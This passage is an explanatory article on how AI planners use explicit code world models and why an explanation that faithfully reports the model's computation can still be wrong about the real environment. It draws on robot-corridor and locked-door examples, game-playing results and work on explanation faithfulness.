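# Faithful to the model, wrong about the world: explaining planners that exploit errors in explicit world models

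## What is a world model, and how does an agent plan with one?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an agent's representation of what each action does in each situation. The agent can use it to try out actions before taking any of them. Chess programs do this when they look several moves ahead, and so does a self-driving car that compares paths around a parked lorry. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a description of how the environment works, which lets the agent simulate the effects of its actions and reason before it acts.

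The planner is the search procedure that tries out the actions. The environment is the real system in which the chosen action takes effect, such as a street, a warehouse floor or a game of Connect Four. In experiments, the environment is often a program too. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for games, in which the planner searches its own model of the game, while the true game determines what actually happens when the planner makes a move. Researchers can then compare the two programs state by state, which they can't do with a physical environment.

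### States, actions and returns

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest set of variables that, together with future control inputs (a roboticist's term for actions), determines how the system will evolve, regardless of what happened earlier. Which variables belong in the state depends on the task. Position, orientation and speed may be enough for a car navigating a city, but for a racing car the engine, tyres and suspension matter as well.

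An *action* is a choice open to the agent in a state. A *transition* is one step, made up of a state, an action and the state that follows. A *trajectory* is a sequence of transitions. Each transition has a *reward*, a number that scores it, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. (Some authors give later rewards less weight.) A *policy*, written π, is a rule that picks an action in every state.

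A robot has to carry a tray down a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 6. On each move it can walk one cell or run two. Each move loses it 1 point, and reaching cell 6 earns it 10. Walking all the way takes six moves, for a return of 4, while running takes three, for a return of 7.

Those figures assume a dry floor, and here the notation becomes useful. P stands for the true dynamics: P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. P̂, or "P-hat", stands for the corresponding probabilities in the world model, a pair of symbols that Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, also use. Where chance plays no part, each of them shrinks to a function with a single next state as its output. The true return of a policy is what it earns on average in the environment over H steps:

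J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H], with states that follow P.

The predicted return Ĵ(π) is the same sum, but with states that follow P̂. A plan, or fixed sequence of actions, is the simplest kind of policy, so both symbols apply to plans too. World models usually also predict rewards, and errors in those predictions distort Ĵ just as errors in the dynamics do.

Suppose cell 4 of the real corridor is wet, a robot that runs onto it falls, and a fall ends the trip. The world model doesn't include the wet floor, so Ĵ is 7 for the plan of running three times. In the environment, the robot completes one move, falls on the next and never arrives, so J is −2. For the plan of walking, Ĵ and J are both 4.

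### Planning by simulation

A planner has no access to J. It works with Ĵ, in three steps that it repeats until the task ends:

1. Propose some sequences of actions.
2. Roll each one out in the world model. The planner gives the model the current state and the first action, takes the state that the model predicts, gives that back with the second action, and so on for H steps, adding up the rewards.
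3. Execute the first action of the best sequence in the environment, observe the new state, and start again.

Only 21 sequences of moves in the corridor end at cell 6, so a planner can roll out every one. Only one takes three moves, and the robot runs.

Trying every sequence of actions soon becomes impossible as an agent looks further ahead. Connect Four offers up to seven moves a turn, so looking ten moves ahead means considering up to about 282 million sequences. *Tree search* keeps sequences that begin alike in one tree, whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions. The simplest version, breadth-first search, visits every state one action away, then every state two actions away, until it reaches the goal. Monte Carlo tree search explores more selectively, through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current state and moves down the tree, taking the action with the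 highest value of Q̂(s,a) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)) at every node. Here Q̂ is the average return of the earlier simulations that took this action, N counts visits, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, the search adds a node and estimates its value, often by playing random moves to the end of the game. It then passes the result back up the tree to update the averages. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes et al., 2025) runs 1,000 simulations before each move. When it uses random play, it plays ten games from each new node, so choosing one real move can take up to 10,000 simulated games in the world model.

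A steering angle or a motor torque can take any value in a range, so there is no finite list of branches to search. For such problems engineers use *model-predictive control*. At each moment the controller looks for the sequence of actions that does best in the model over a fixed horizon, say the next two seconds. It applies only the first action, measures the resulting state, moves the horizon forward by one step and solves the problem again. Some controllers solve it by following gradients through the model; others sample a few hundred random sequences, keep the best, sample again around those, and repeat. Replanning corrects small errors because each round starts from a measured state instead of a predicted one. Gammelli and colleagues describe such feedback in robots generally as a loop of seeing, thinking and acting. But replanning doesn't correct the model's rules. A robot that has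 run safely to cell 2 will replan with the same model, choose to run again, and fall at cell 4.

### Where world models come from

People wrote the early world models by hand, and still write many that way. MuJoCo, a physics simulator, computes how jointed bodies move under forces. OpenSpiel, a software library, implements board and card games. Either is a world model when a planner searches it. In research on automatically written models, they more often stand in for the environment.

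World models can also be written in languages made for the purpose, such as the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. PDDL describes each action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and its effects, the facts that it changes. For example, the action "open door" might require the robot to be at the door and hold the key, and have the effect that the door is open. A domain file lists the actions, and a problem file gives the starting state and the goal. A classical planner then looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses PDDL for the coarse outline of a plan and a Python program, written by a language model, for the individual moves.

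A neural network can instead learn the dynamics from recorded transitions. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The well-known agents MuZero and Dreamer plan or practise inside such models. Nobody has to understand the environment well enough to write down its rules, and the network can work from raw images. But it needs a lot of data, and no one can read its weights as rules. Piriyakulkij and colleagues mention Diamond, a neural model of video games that still sometimes predicted, after almost 100 hours of observations, that a player could walk through a wall or teleport.

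More recently researchers have turned to language models as programmers. Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, gave the result its name, the *code world model*, and the developers of a system called WorldCoder reached the idea independently at about the same time. For the corridor, such a model could look like this:

```python
GOAL = 6                                    # corridor cells 0 to 6

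def next_state(cell, action):
    return min(cell + {"walk": 1, "run": 2}[action], GOAL)

def legal_actions(cell):
    return [] if is_terminal(cell) else ["walk", "run"]

def is_terminal(cell):
    return cell == GOAL

def reward(cell, action, new_cell):
    return -1 + (10 if new_cell == GOAL else 0)
```

A planner needs only the next state, the reward and a signal that the episode has ended. Dainese and colleagues return all three from one function called `step`. Lehrach and colleagues use separate functions and add two that games require, one for whose turn it is and one for what each player can see. Their language model receives the rules in English and the records of five games, then writes the program. If the program fails to reproduce a recorded transition, the model revises it until every check passes or the budget runs out.

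An agent could instead skip the program and ask the language model directly what would happen next. Serapio and colleagues judge that this has worked poorly so far, especially in long tasks. It is also slow. Dainese and colleagues measured their code as four to six orders of magnitude faster to query. Another option is to ask the language model for the move itself. Lehrach and colleagues tested their planner against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of 2025, and it won or drew level in nine of ten games. Some of those victories are weak evidence of deeper play. In backgammon, all 200 wins came by forfeit because Gemini failed to give a valid move, compared with only 3 of 200 in Connect Four. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* reports that a planner with a code world model beat the language model that had written the code 29 to 1 in Connect Four. All the paper's runs together cost about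 $2.

### What "explicit" means

Hand-written simulators, PDDL domains and code world models are *explicit*, meaning that a person can read, run and edit their rules. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) classes both PDDL domains and executable simulators as symbolic world models.

People can read the model's rules without any training in machine learning. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a rule in the style of Piriyakulkij and colleagues is that a player who touches a skull dies. Anyone can also run the model. They can put the robot in cell 2, choose "walk" and see what the model predicts, even though the robot actually ran. Ahmed and colleagues point out that one or a few new observations can be enough to change the relevant part of a program, whereas it is harder to separate out the relevant part of a neural network. When their agent's predictions fail during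 play, a language model revises the code. In the corridor example, one extra condition in `next_state` would add the wet floor to the model.

World models written as programs vary in how easy they are to read. The nine-line corridor program is easy to understand in full, but Piriyakulkij and colleagues report programs of more than 4,000 lines for their Atari games, and few people could read and understand one of those in a single sitting.

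Even so, a world model written as code appeals to anyone who wants agents that can explain themselves. The planner chose running because the model gave it 7 and walking 4, and anyone who reruns the code will get the same two numbers. No second system is needed to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. Dainese and colleagues call code both reliable and interpretable, but a program can be interpretable without being reliable, as with the readable line that wrongly lets the robot run safely into cell 4. Serapio and colleagues, by contrast, expect code to be the more reliable choice provided that someone can verify it against the environment, and Lehrach and colleagues say that avoiding illegal moves is "contingent on the correctness" of the program.

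An explanation drawn from an explicit world model can therefore report exactly what the agent computed and still be wrong about the environment. Planning makes this more likely than the model's average error suggests, because a search for the highest Ĵ favours plans that the model overrates.

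## When does an explanation taken from the world model report what the agent computed?

The robot ran down the corridor because its planner computed a return of 7 for running and 4 for the alternative. An explanation that gives those two returns is accurate about the robot's computation, even though the robot then fell over. Someone watching might say that the robot ran because the floor was dry. That would be a sensible reason to run, but it can't have been the robot's reason, because its program has no variable for the floor.

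Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two often-confused qualities of an explanation: *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and *plausibility*, how convincing people find it. The dry floor explanation is plausible but unfaithful. They consider this combination possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who reads an explanation of why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes it for the program's actual reasoning. For agents that plan, an explanation is likewise *model-faithful* if it correctly reports what the agent's world model and planner computed.

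Two of their guidelines matter for planners. The first is that people shouldn't judge faithfulness by how good an explanation looks to them, because that measures plausibility. The second is that a test of faithfulness shouldn't rely on the right answers, because an explanation method has to work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes. The robot's fall therefore counts against its world model, not against the faithfulness of the explanation.

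An explanation's usefulness is also poor evidence that it reports what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with highlighted words, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

### Why researchers disagree about measuring it

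Nobody can look up a neural network's reasoning process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives this as the reason researchers use indirect tests and describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

One common test, *sufficiency*, keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation names and checks whether the model's score stays about the same. Another, *comprehensiveness*, deletes those parts and checks whether the score drops. For example, a bank's model refuses a loan to anyone with a low income or large debts, and an applicant has both. The explanation "low income" passes the sufficiency test because a low income is enough for a refusal, but it fails the comprehensiveness test because the model would still refuse the loan over the debts.

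Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight measures of faithfulness in a common mathematical form. They showed that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure can each rank the same two explanations in the opposite order to the others. They think none of these is the correct measure. Nobody can judge whether an explanation is accurate without first settling what it claims, for instance that low income was enough for the refusal or that the refusal depended on it. They studied only explanations that select or weight parts of an input, but an explanation such as "it ran because running is faster" has the same ambiguity.

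Results also depend on which cases the researchers test. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, measure sufficiency by how often the model makes the same decision in other cases where the stated reason holds. For example, the explanation "it ran because a run covers two cells in one move" is true in the program from cells 0 to 4. The planner runs from cells 0, 2 and 4. From cells 1 and 3, walking first takes just as few moves, and a planner that breaks ties by choosing the first action on its list will walk. The explanation's sufficiency is therefore 100% if the robot is only ever in even-numbered cells, and 60% if it is equally likely to be in any of the five.

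### Why an explicit model seems to settle the matter

When the world model is a program, its owner can record every line that runs, which removes the main obstacle to reporting what the agent computed. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sets E(f) = f for models that people can read directly, meaning that the explanation E of the model f is the model itself. If the planner executed the line that adds 2 to the robot's position, then quoting that line reports part of the computation.

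Anyone can check this by experiment. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes *behavioural* faithfulness, which researchers can judge from the written reasoning alone, from *mechanistic* faithfulness, which requires the stated steps to play a causal part in producing the action. To test the corridor explanation by the stricter standard, change the program so that a run covers only one cell, and run the planner again. Both actions now return 4, the tie goes to walking, and the robot walks. (An unchanged choice would be harder to interpret. Like the loan applicant, a move can have two reasons, each of them enough.)

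Researchers have made this argument for language models since at least 2023. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a logic problem into a formal language and a conventional solver solves it. *Logic-LM* guarantees that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition is about whether the formulation matches the original problem. A solver executes a bad formulation as exactly as a good one, and a report of its steps would be equally faithful to what it did.

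Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept the argument without a test, because they regard "inherently interpretable" as "merely a claim that needs to be verified". They cite attention, the weighting that some neural networks give to parts of their input. Researchers treated it as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that view. A planner with a code world model has a stronger claim to being interpretable than attention does, but its program is only one part of the agent.

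### From the rules of a game to a move

The game-playing agent that Lehrach and colleagues built at Google DeepMind in 2025 is a good test case for the claim because they published its prompts, samples of its code and its results for each game.

Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the program from the rules and five recorded games of random play. Software turns every recorded transition into unit tests, which compare the program's next state, rewards, legal moves and observations with the recorded ones and fail if the code crashes. To revise a program, Gemini gets its code and the error message from a failed test. The system keeps many candidate programs and tends to repair those that pass many tests or have had few repairs. It can make up to 500 attempts. Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four took two calls to Gemini on average and backgammon about 17, while gin rummy used all 500. A program that passes every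 test can still be wrong about positions that the five games never reached.

Before each real move, the agent runs tree search in the finished program to simulate play. Some games need two more functions, which Gemini also writes. An *inference function* estimates what the player can't see, such as an opponent's cards, and a *value function* estimates how good a position is before the game ends.

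Lehrach and colleagues tested the planner on ten games, four of which they invented so that they couldn't have been in Gemini's training data. The planner played each game against Gemini 100 times going first and 100 times going second. Gemini chose its moves directly and forfeited if it failed to give a valid one. For the games with hidden information, these results come from programs whose training records included that information.

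| Game | Hidden information? | Planner's result over 200 games | Forfeits by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 5 wins, 195 draws | 0 |
| Connect Four | No | 200 wins | 3 |
| Backgammon | No | 200 wins | 200 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | No | 182 wins, 17 losses, 1 draw | 0 |
| Generalized chess (new) | No | 200 wins | 189 |
| Quadranto (new) | Yes | 166 wins, 26 losses, 8 draws | 16 |
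| Hand of war (new) | Yes | 68 wins, 118 losses, 14 draws | 16 |
| Bargaining | Yes | Average score 8.9 to 4.0 | 1 |
| Leduc poker | Yes | Average score 0.8 to −0.8 | 0 |
| Gin rummy | Yes | Average score 121.8 to −121.8 | 199 |

Gemini clearly beat the planner only at Hand of war, but forfeits decided three of the planner's most lopsided wins. The worst case is gin rummy, where the program reproduced only about three quarters of fresh transitions (75% in the paper's table, 79% in its text). The agent itself forfeited 94% of its gin rummy games against a planner that searched the true rules and made no invalid moves.

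In backgammon, the programs reproduced 99.93% of fresh transitions, yet the planner that searched them lost 185 of 200 games to the planner with the true rules. According to the paper's text, the two planners are similarly good in every game without hidden information, but its backgammon figures contradict this.

### Which parts of the choice the rules explain

The rules are the easiest part to explain faithfully. The tic-tac-toe program that Lehrach and colleagues print lists the eight winning lines, and the search checks positions against that list. If the agent takes the centre square to complete a diagonal, an explanation can accurately report what the agent computed by quoting that diagonal's entry in the list.

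But the rules alone don't determine the robot's move. If the corridor planner looks only two moves ahead, no sequence reaches cell 6, so every sequence returns −2 and the robot walks because walking comes first on the list. With a value function that gives one point for each cell covered, the robot runs instead. Both robots use the same `next_state`, so an explanation based only on the rules can't account for the difference. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) treats the environment, as captured in the world model, and the decision-making algorithm as separate things to explain.

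In Lehrach and colleagues' agent, the value functions are checked much less than the rules. Gemini writes each one in a single attempt, and the tests in its prompt require only that the function return a number and that finished games get their actual reward. The estimates for unfinished positions can't be tested this way because the recorded games don't contain correct values to compare them with. Instead, the system writes several value functions and holds a tournament between them inside its own program, so one could win because of an error in that program. The final agent used value functions only in Generalized tic-tac-toe and Bargaining, the two games where they helped. In the other games it relied on the results of random play, which also aren't part of the game's rules.

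One such estimate comes from bargaining, where two players divide a pool of items that are worth different amounts to each of them, and neither knows the other's values. One of the printed value functions estimates that a player will end up with half of what the whole pool is worth to them. If the opponent has made an offer, the function returns the offer or that half, whichever is larger. For a pool worth 10 and an offer worth 4, it returns 5. The explanation "It turned down 4 because holding out was worth 5" could accurately report the numbers in the search, but the 5 would come from Gemini's assumption about fair splits, not from lookahead.

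Each simulation has to start from a complete state, so when some information is hidden, the inference function makes up a state that fits what the player has seen. The unit tests check that the invented history would have produced the player's own observations. As Lehrach and colleagues acknowledge, passing these tests shows that a guess is possible, not that it is likely. One printed Bargaining program draws each of the opponent's values at random from 0 to 10. Another, whose training records left out the hidden information, always sets them to 3, 3 and 4. With the second program, an explanation might be that the agent gave away the third kind of item "because the opponent values it most". This would correctly report the calculation, but most people would take it to mean that the agent had learned something from the opponent's offers, when the program in fact assigns that item a value of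 4 for every opponent.

An explanation can also claim more than the search established. The agent's 1,000 simulations add only about 1,000 positions to the tree, while Connect Four has up to 2,800 sequences of one to four moves. This search is often enough to win, but it doesn't support an explanation such as "the opponent has no winning reply", because the agent computed only that one move did better than the others over 1,000 simulations.

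### Conditions for a model-faithful explanation

Reading an explanation off a code world model therefore doesn't make it model-faithful by construction. Five conditions have to hold.

1. *The explanation quotes the program that the planner searched.* Lehrach and colleagues' system writes five programs for each game and picks one at random for each match, so an explanation can easily quote the wrong one. The two Bargaining programs above would give different accounts of the same offer. Agents that revise their code during play, like the one that Ahmed and colleagues built, have the same problem over time. If the robot falls at cell 4 and someone then adds the wet floor to its program, the new version can't explain why it ran.

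2. *The explanation reports the value estimates and the limits of the search.* The corridor planner that looks two moves ahead fails this condition if its explanation is "it walked because walking gets it to cell 6". Its search never reached cell 6. The robot walked because of a tie.

3. *The sentence comes from the record of the search.* A fixed template can fill in the two returns, 7 and 4. A language model that writes the explanation afterwards may add the dry floor, because people do give such reasons for running. Jacovi and Goldberg note that when developers train a text generator on human explanations, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. The risk remains even if everything before the last step is exact: *Logic-LM* lets either fixed rules or a language model put the solver's answer into words. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model drafts answers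 to questions such as why a game-playing agent crafts a pickaxe instead of a sword. The method then picks out the claims in the draft and checks them against evidence from software tools. Checking of this kind can catch an invented reason, but only if the tools have access to the computation that produced the move.

4. *The agent has to plan with the model.* Lehrach and colleagues also trained neural networks inside their programs, for 10 million steps each, and let them play without any search. In Connect Four the network lost all 200 games to the tree-search agent, although both relied on code world models of the same game. The rules had shaped the network's training, but quoting them doesn't explain why it made a particular move. Other agents can consult a model or ignore it. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that writes a program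 of a puzzle game and can still send moves to the game without trying them in the program. Even an agent that does consult its model may not act on the result. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents with access to a simulator hesitated, over-analysed and misinterpreted what it showed them.

5. *The explanation discloses fallback moves.* In games with hidden information, Lehrach and colleagues' agent makes up to ten attempts to construct a state that fits its observations. If the search then fails, for example because the program is wrong about when the game ends, the agent plays a random legal move. No rule explains that move, however well one might seem to fit. A fallback can also sit inside the model. In an experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner asked a language model for each next state,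 and whenever the software couldn't read the reply, it assumed that the action had changed nothing. The planner scored 0.0, against 5.0 for a simple rule of thumb with no model at all. The paper concedes that this score mixes false predictions with unreadable replies, and its script now logs the failures separately. Until it did, "the agent avoided this action because it would have had no effect" might have been a description of a formatting error.

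An agent can meet all five conditions on one move and fail on the next, for instance when a search crashes halfway through a game. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful everywhere. For a planner, it is natural to assess faithfulness one move at a time. Anyone can rerun the search and compare the explanation with it if the agent saves the program version, the random seed, the guessed states, the value estimates and the visit counts, but if it saves only the chosen move and a paragraph of reasons, readers can judge only whether the reasons sound plausible.

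## What does such an explanation leave open about the environment?

Suppose a robot's software saves all of that, and the explanation matches the record exactly. Nobody yet knows whether the plan will work.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels from a mail room to an office. Its world model contains two routes. One takes 3 steps: drive to a door, push it open, drive through. The other goes round a courtyard and takes 7. The planner picks the shorter route, but the real door is locked. The robot drives to the door, pushes it, drives back and takes the courtyard route, so the parcel arrives after 10 steps.

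If someone asks why the robot went to the door, its software prints this:

> The planner found a 3-step route through the door and a 7-step route around the courtyard. It picks the route with the fewest steps. The door opens when the robot pushes it, so the robot will be in the office after 3 steps. The courtyard route would have taken 7 steps.

| Clause | Subject of the claim | How to check it | True? |
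|---|---|---|---|
| The planner found routes of 3 and 7 steps | Computation | Rerun the search | Yes |
| It picks the route with the fewest steps | Computation | Read the planner's code | Yes |
| The door opens when the robot pushes it | World | Push the door | No |
| The robot will be in the office after 3 steps | World | Let the robot drive | No |
| The courtyard route would have taken 7 | World | Drive round the courtyard | Yes |

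People learn nothing about the real door by rerunning the search, however often they do it. Everyday explanations hide this by leaving out the words "in the robot's model." It is true that in the robot's model, the door opens when the robot pushes it. Adding those words to every sentence would make the whole explanation true, but it would then guarantee nothing about the office.

An explanation of this kind therefore depends on two links. The *explanation–model link* holds if the explanation is model-faithful. The *model–environment link* holds if the model's predictions match what happens when the agent acts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write the same chain as f ← h* ← g*, where the explanation g* approximates the model h*, which approximates the real phenomenon f. For a planner, f is P and h* is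 P̂. They call the link between f and h* "model-world", a name they take from Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024).

Faithfulness concerns only how well an explanation matches the model, not how well the model matches the environment. When an explanation can make its own predictions, Subhash and colleagues compare them with the model's predictions rather than the true outcome.

Belle (2025) builds the distinction into a logic in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*. In this logic, [a]α means that α holds after action a, and Kα means that α holds in every world the agent considers possible, given what it has sensed. For the robot at the start, K[push]open is true and [push]open is false. Belle allows this because the worlds the agent considers possible need not include the real one. If they always did, Kα would imply α, so an agent could not have false beliefs.

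Some planning researchers aim instead for agreement between the observer's model and the agent's. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes *model reconciliation*, in which an explanation proposes changes that bring the two models into line. A caretaker who adopted the robot's mistaken model would expect a locked door to open. In Belle's version, the user can correct the agent, and the user's knowledge is treated as the truth. This works as long as the user knows the current state of the door. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation in robotics, requires the transitions in a robot's model to be consistent with the real world. It adds that people can write such a model by hand as a set of rules but will find it hard to make the set complete.

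### Four combinations

Either link can fail while the other holds. In the examples below, the door is still locked, and the courtyard path is muddy but the robot's program has no variable for mud.

| Explanation | Model-faithful? | World-accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| "The planner turned down the courtyard route, which takes 7 steps, because it had counted fewer for the door." | Yes | Yes |
| "The robot chose the door because the door opens at a push." | Yes | No |
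| "The robot avoided the courtyard because the path there muddies its wheels." | No | Yes |
| "The robot chose the door because the door slides open when anything comes near." | No | No |

The mud is the most likely to mislead people, because anyone who looks will find it and will probably trust the explanation more. But the robot will still head for the door if the caretaker paves the path.

A world model with a false rule can also yield explanations that are entirely true. When the robot takes a parcel 2 steps down the hall to the canteen, neither its route nor the reasons for it involve the door. How much of the model has to be right depends on the claim. "The robot will be in the office after 3 steps" requires three correct transitions. "That is quicker than the courtyard" also requires the seven transitions of the detour to be correct. If each predicted transition independently had a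 99% chance of being right, all three would be right 97% of the time and all ten about 90% of the time. A planner's predictions are right less often, because its search favours routes that the model overrates. "There is no quicker route" requires still more, since it fails if the building has a service hatch that nobody put into the program.

Some errors are harmless. If getting through the door really took 5 steps, the explanation would give the wrong number, but the route through the door would still be shorter than the detour. Sullivan points out that scientific models are full of *idealisations*, or deliberate distortions, and that strict truth has never been the standard in science. Counting every move as one step, however long it takes, is an idealisation, but treating a locked door as one that opens is not, because the choice of route depends on whether the door opens.

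### Half-true contrasts

*The Mirror Agent Model* notes that explanations in planning commonly compare the agent's decision with other courses of action. Such a contrastive explanation makes a claim about each option, and one claim can be true while the other is false. In the locked-door case, the claim about the chosen route was false, so the error showed up when the robot first pushed the door.

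The model can also be wrong in the opposite direction, with the door marked as locked when the caretaker unlocked it months ago. The robot goes round the courtyard and arrives after 7 steps, as predicted. Its explanation is "The courtyard takes 7 steps, and the door is locked." This is right about the courtyard but wrong about the door, and no delivery will expose the error because the robot never goes near the door. A log of a thousand punctual deliveries would look like excellent evidence for the model, but it would contain no evidence about whether the door is locked, the claim that determines the route every time.

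An explanation can also answer "why this rather than that?" by changing the situation instead of the action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) generates an earlier state from which the agent would have chosen the action the user had in mind. For the robot, the answer might be "It would have gone to the door if its map had shown the door unlocked." People can confirm this by editing the map and rerunning the planner. The explanation leaves open whether the real door is locked, but it shows people that this is the fact to check.

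### Why a better model doesn't close the gap

Oh and Jin argue that the two links do not merge as the model improves, so even a perfectly faithful account of a near-perfect model is not as good as an account of the world. They are writing about scientists who train an opaque neural network on data, apply an explanation method to it and hope to learn something about nature. These scientists want a claim about *structure*, by which Oh and Jin mean the phenomenon's causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation.

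They argue that no way of combining or tightening the two checks can certify a claim about the phenomenon's structure, because neither check takes that structure as an input. Reliability compares the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. They work through three cases, each with wider agreement between the model and the phenomenon than the one before.

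In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained neural networks to detect a viral respiratory infection in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Explanation methods then highlighted, among other regions, the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. The explanations were faithful, because swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the network's output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. But the markers predicted illness only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations didn't show that the markers were a less reliable sign of illness than the lungs, and the researchers had to know where the images came from to see the problem.

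Suppose a misleading feature, such as how patients are positioned for the image, accompanies the illness everywhere anyone can test. A network that detects posture and one that detects disease would make identical predictions on all available data, so no validation score could distinguish them. Adding hospitals doesn't help if the pattern holds there too. An ill patient positioned as healthy people are would reveal the difference, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers have to produce the case on purpose, for example by editing an image or finding a ward that positions everyone the same way, which requires them to suspect posture already.

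In the last case, no feature is misleading. Two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one works the way the phenomenon does. Both are reliable, and both can have faithful explanations. A scientist who happens to have the model with the right mechanism forms a true belief about the phenomenon's mechanism only by luck, because she would have had equally good grounds for trusting the other model.

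This last case is less of a worry for planning than for science. If P̂ equalled P for every state and action, every claim about what an action leads to would be true, however oddly the program computed it. Only claims about why it does so could still be wrong, such as the claim that a door opens because it has no lock. The posture case is the more serious problem for planning, because the model matches all the recorded data but the plan depends on something the data doesn't cover.

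### What changes when people can read the rules

Here are two rival rules for the door:

```python
def push_door_a(hour):
    return "open"

def push_door_b(hour):
    return "open" if 8 <= hour < 18 else "shut"
```

The robot's log records 500 pushes, all between nine and five, and the door opened every time. Both rules reproduce the log perfectly, so the robot's owner is in the same position as the scientist with the two networks. But anyone who reads the two functions can see that they predict different results from six in the evening, and can push the door at seven to test which is right. With an opaque network, researchers first have to find out what it relies on, which is why they needed the swapped markers.

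It is also clear what an explicit rule represents. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that ordinary deep networks don't meet the conditions for representing a phenomenon scientifically, because nobody has interpreted their parts, and that design constraints drawn from theory can supply what is missing. A function called `push_door_a` has an interpretation from the start. It specifies a mechanism explicitly, at least at the level of pushes and doors, so a single locked door is enough to refute it.

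Someone who reads only the first function, though, will find no mention of opening hours. The idea that a door might have them comes from knowing about buildings, which is the sort of outside premise that Oh and Jin say the scientist has to supply.

They also consider the reply that researchers could build the right structure into the model, so that a faithful explanation would have to describe it. They accept that this can work, but then the structure comes from the people who assumed it, and neither reliability nor faithfulness helped establish it. This is normal for code world models. If a programmer wrote that the door opens when pushed, a faithful explanation repeats that assumption and shouldn't count as further evidence for it. A built-in rule also covers only its own level of detail. The function covers pushing and opening but omits the latch, an omission that matters only when the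 latch sticks.

### Readable models as sources of hypotheses

The economist Thomas Schelling built a model of segregation that was easy enough to follow that he ran it by hand, with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. Each coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, although no coin requires more than 30% of its neighbours to be like itself. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, uses this model to separate three questions: how the simulation works, how segregation could come about, and why actual cities are segregated. The rules fully explain how the simulation works. They also give a *how-possibly* explanation, a mechanism that could produce segregation. They did not explain segregation in real cities until researchers had evidence that such preferences drive people's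 moves, and gathering even limited evidence took years.

Sullivan says that in the meantime the model lacked empirical support for the link between model and target, and she calls this lack *link uncertainty*. She thinks it matters much more than opacity, and compares neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so the network can help to explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. It picked the gay man out of a pair 91% of the time when it had five pictures of each, and its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones in the womb. But the network relied partly on grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

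Sullivan concludes that a poorly supported model can still suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. Oh and Jin accept this weaker use but caution that a faithful description of a model is only a description of an instrument until theory, other evidence or a possible test connects it to the phenomenon. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, proposes treating machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which capture regularities but are not meant to give the mechanism behind them.

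The robot's explanation is quite good as a hypothesis. "The door opens when the robot pushes it" is specific, the plan depends on it, and a person can test it in a few seconds, with much less effort than many scientific hypotheses require.

### The reliabilist reply

Someone might argue that mechanisms don't matter when the predictions come true. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends a view of this kind, *computational reliabilism*, on which a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are usually true. On this view, showing how the algorithm reached the output doesn't justify believing it. Durán considers such a justification circular because it appeals to the same functions that produced the output.

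His example is a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. By his account, it was right about 95% of the time. When its developers retrained it on random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original result wasn't an artefact. Tracing exactly which facial measurements led to the label "criminal" would not give anyone a reason to believe that the person was a criminal.

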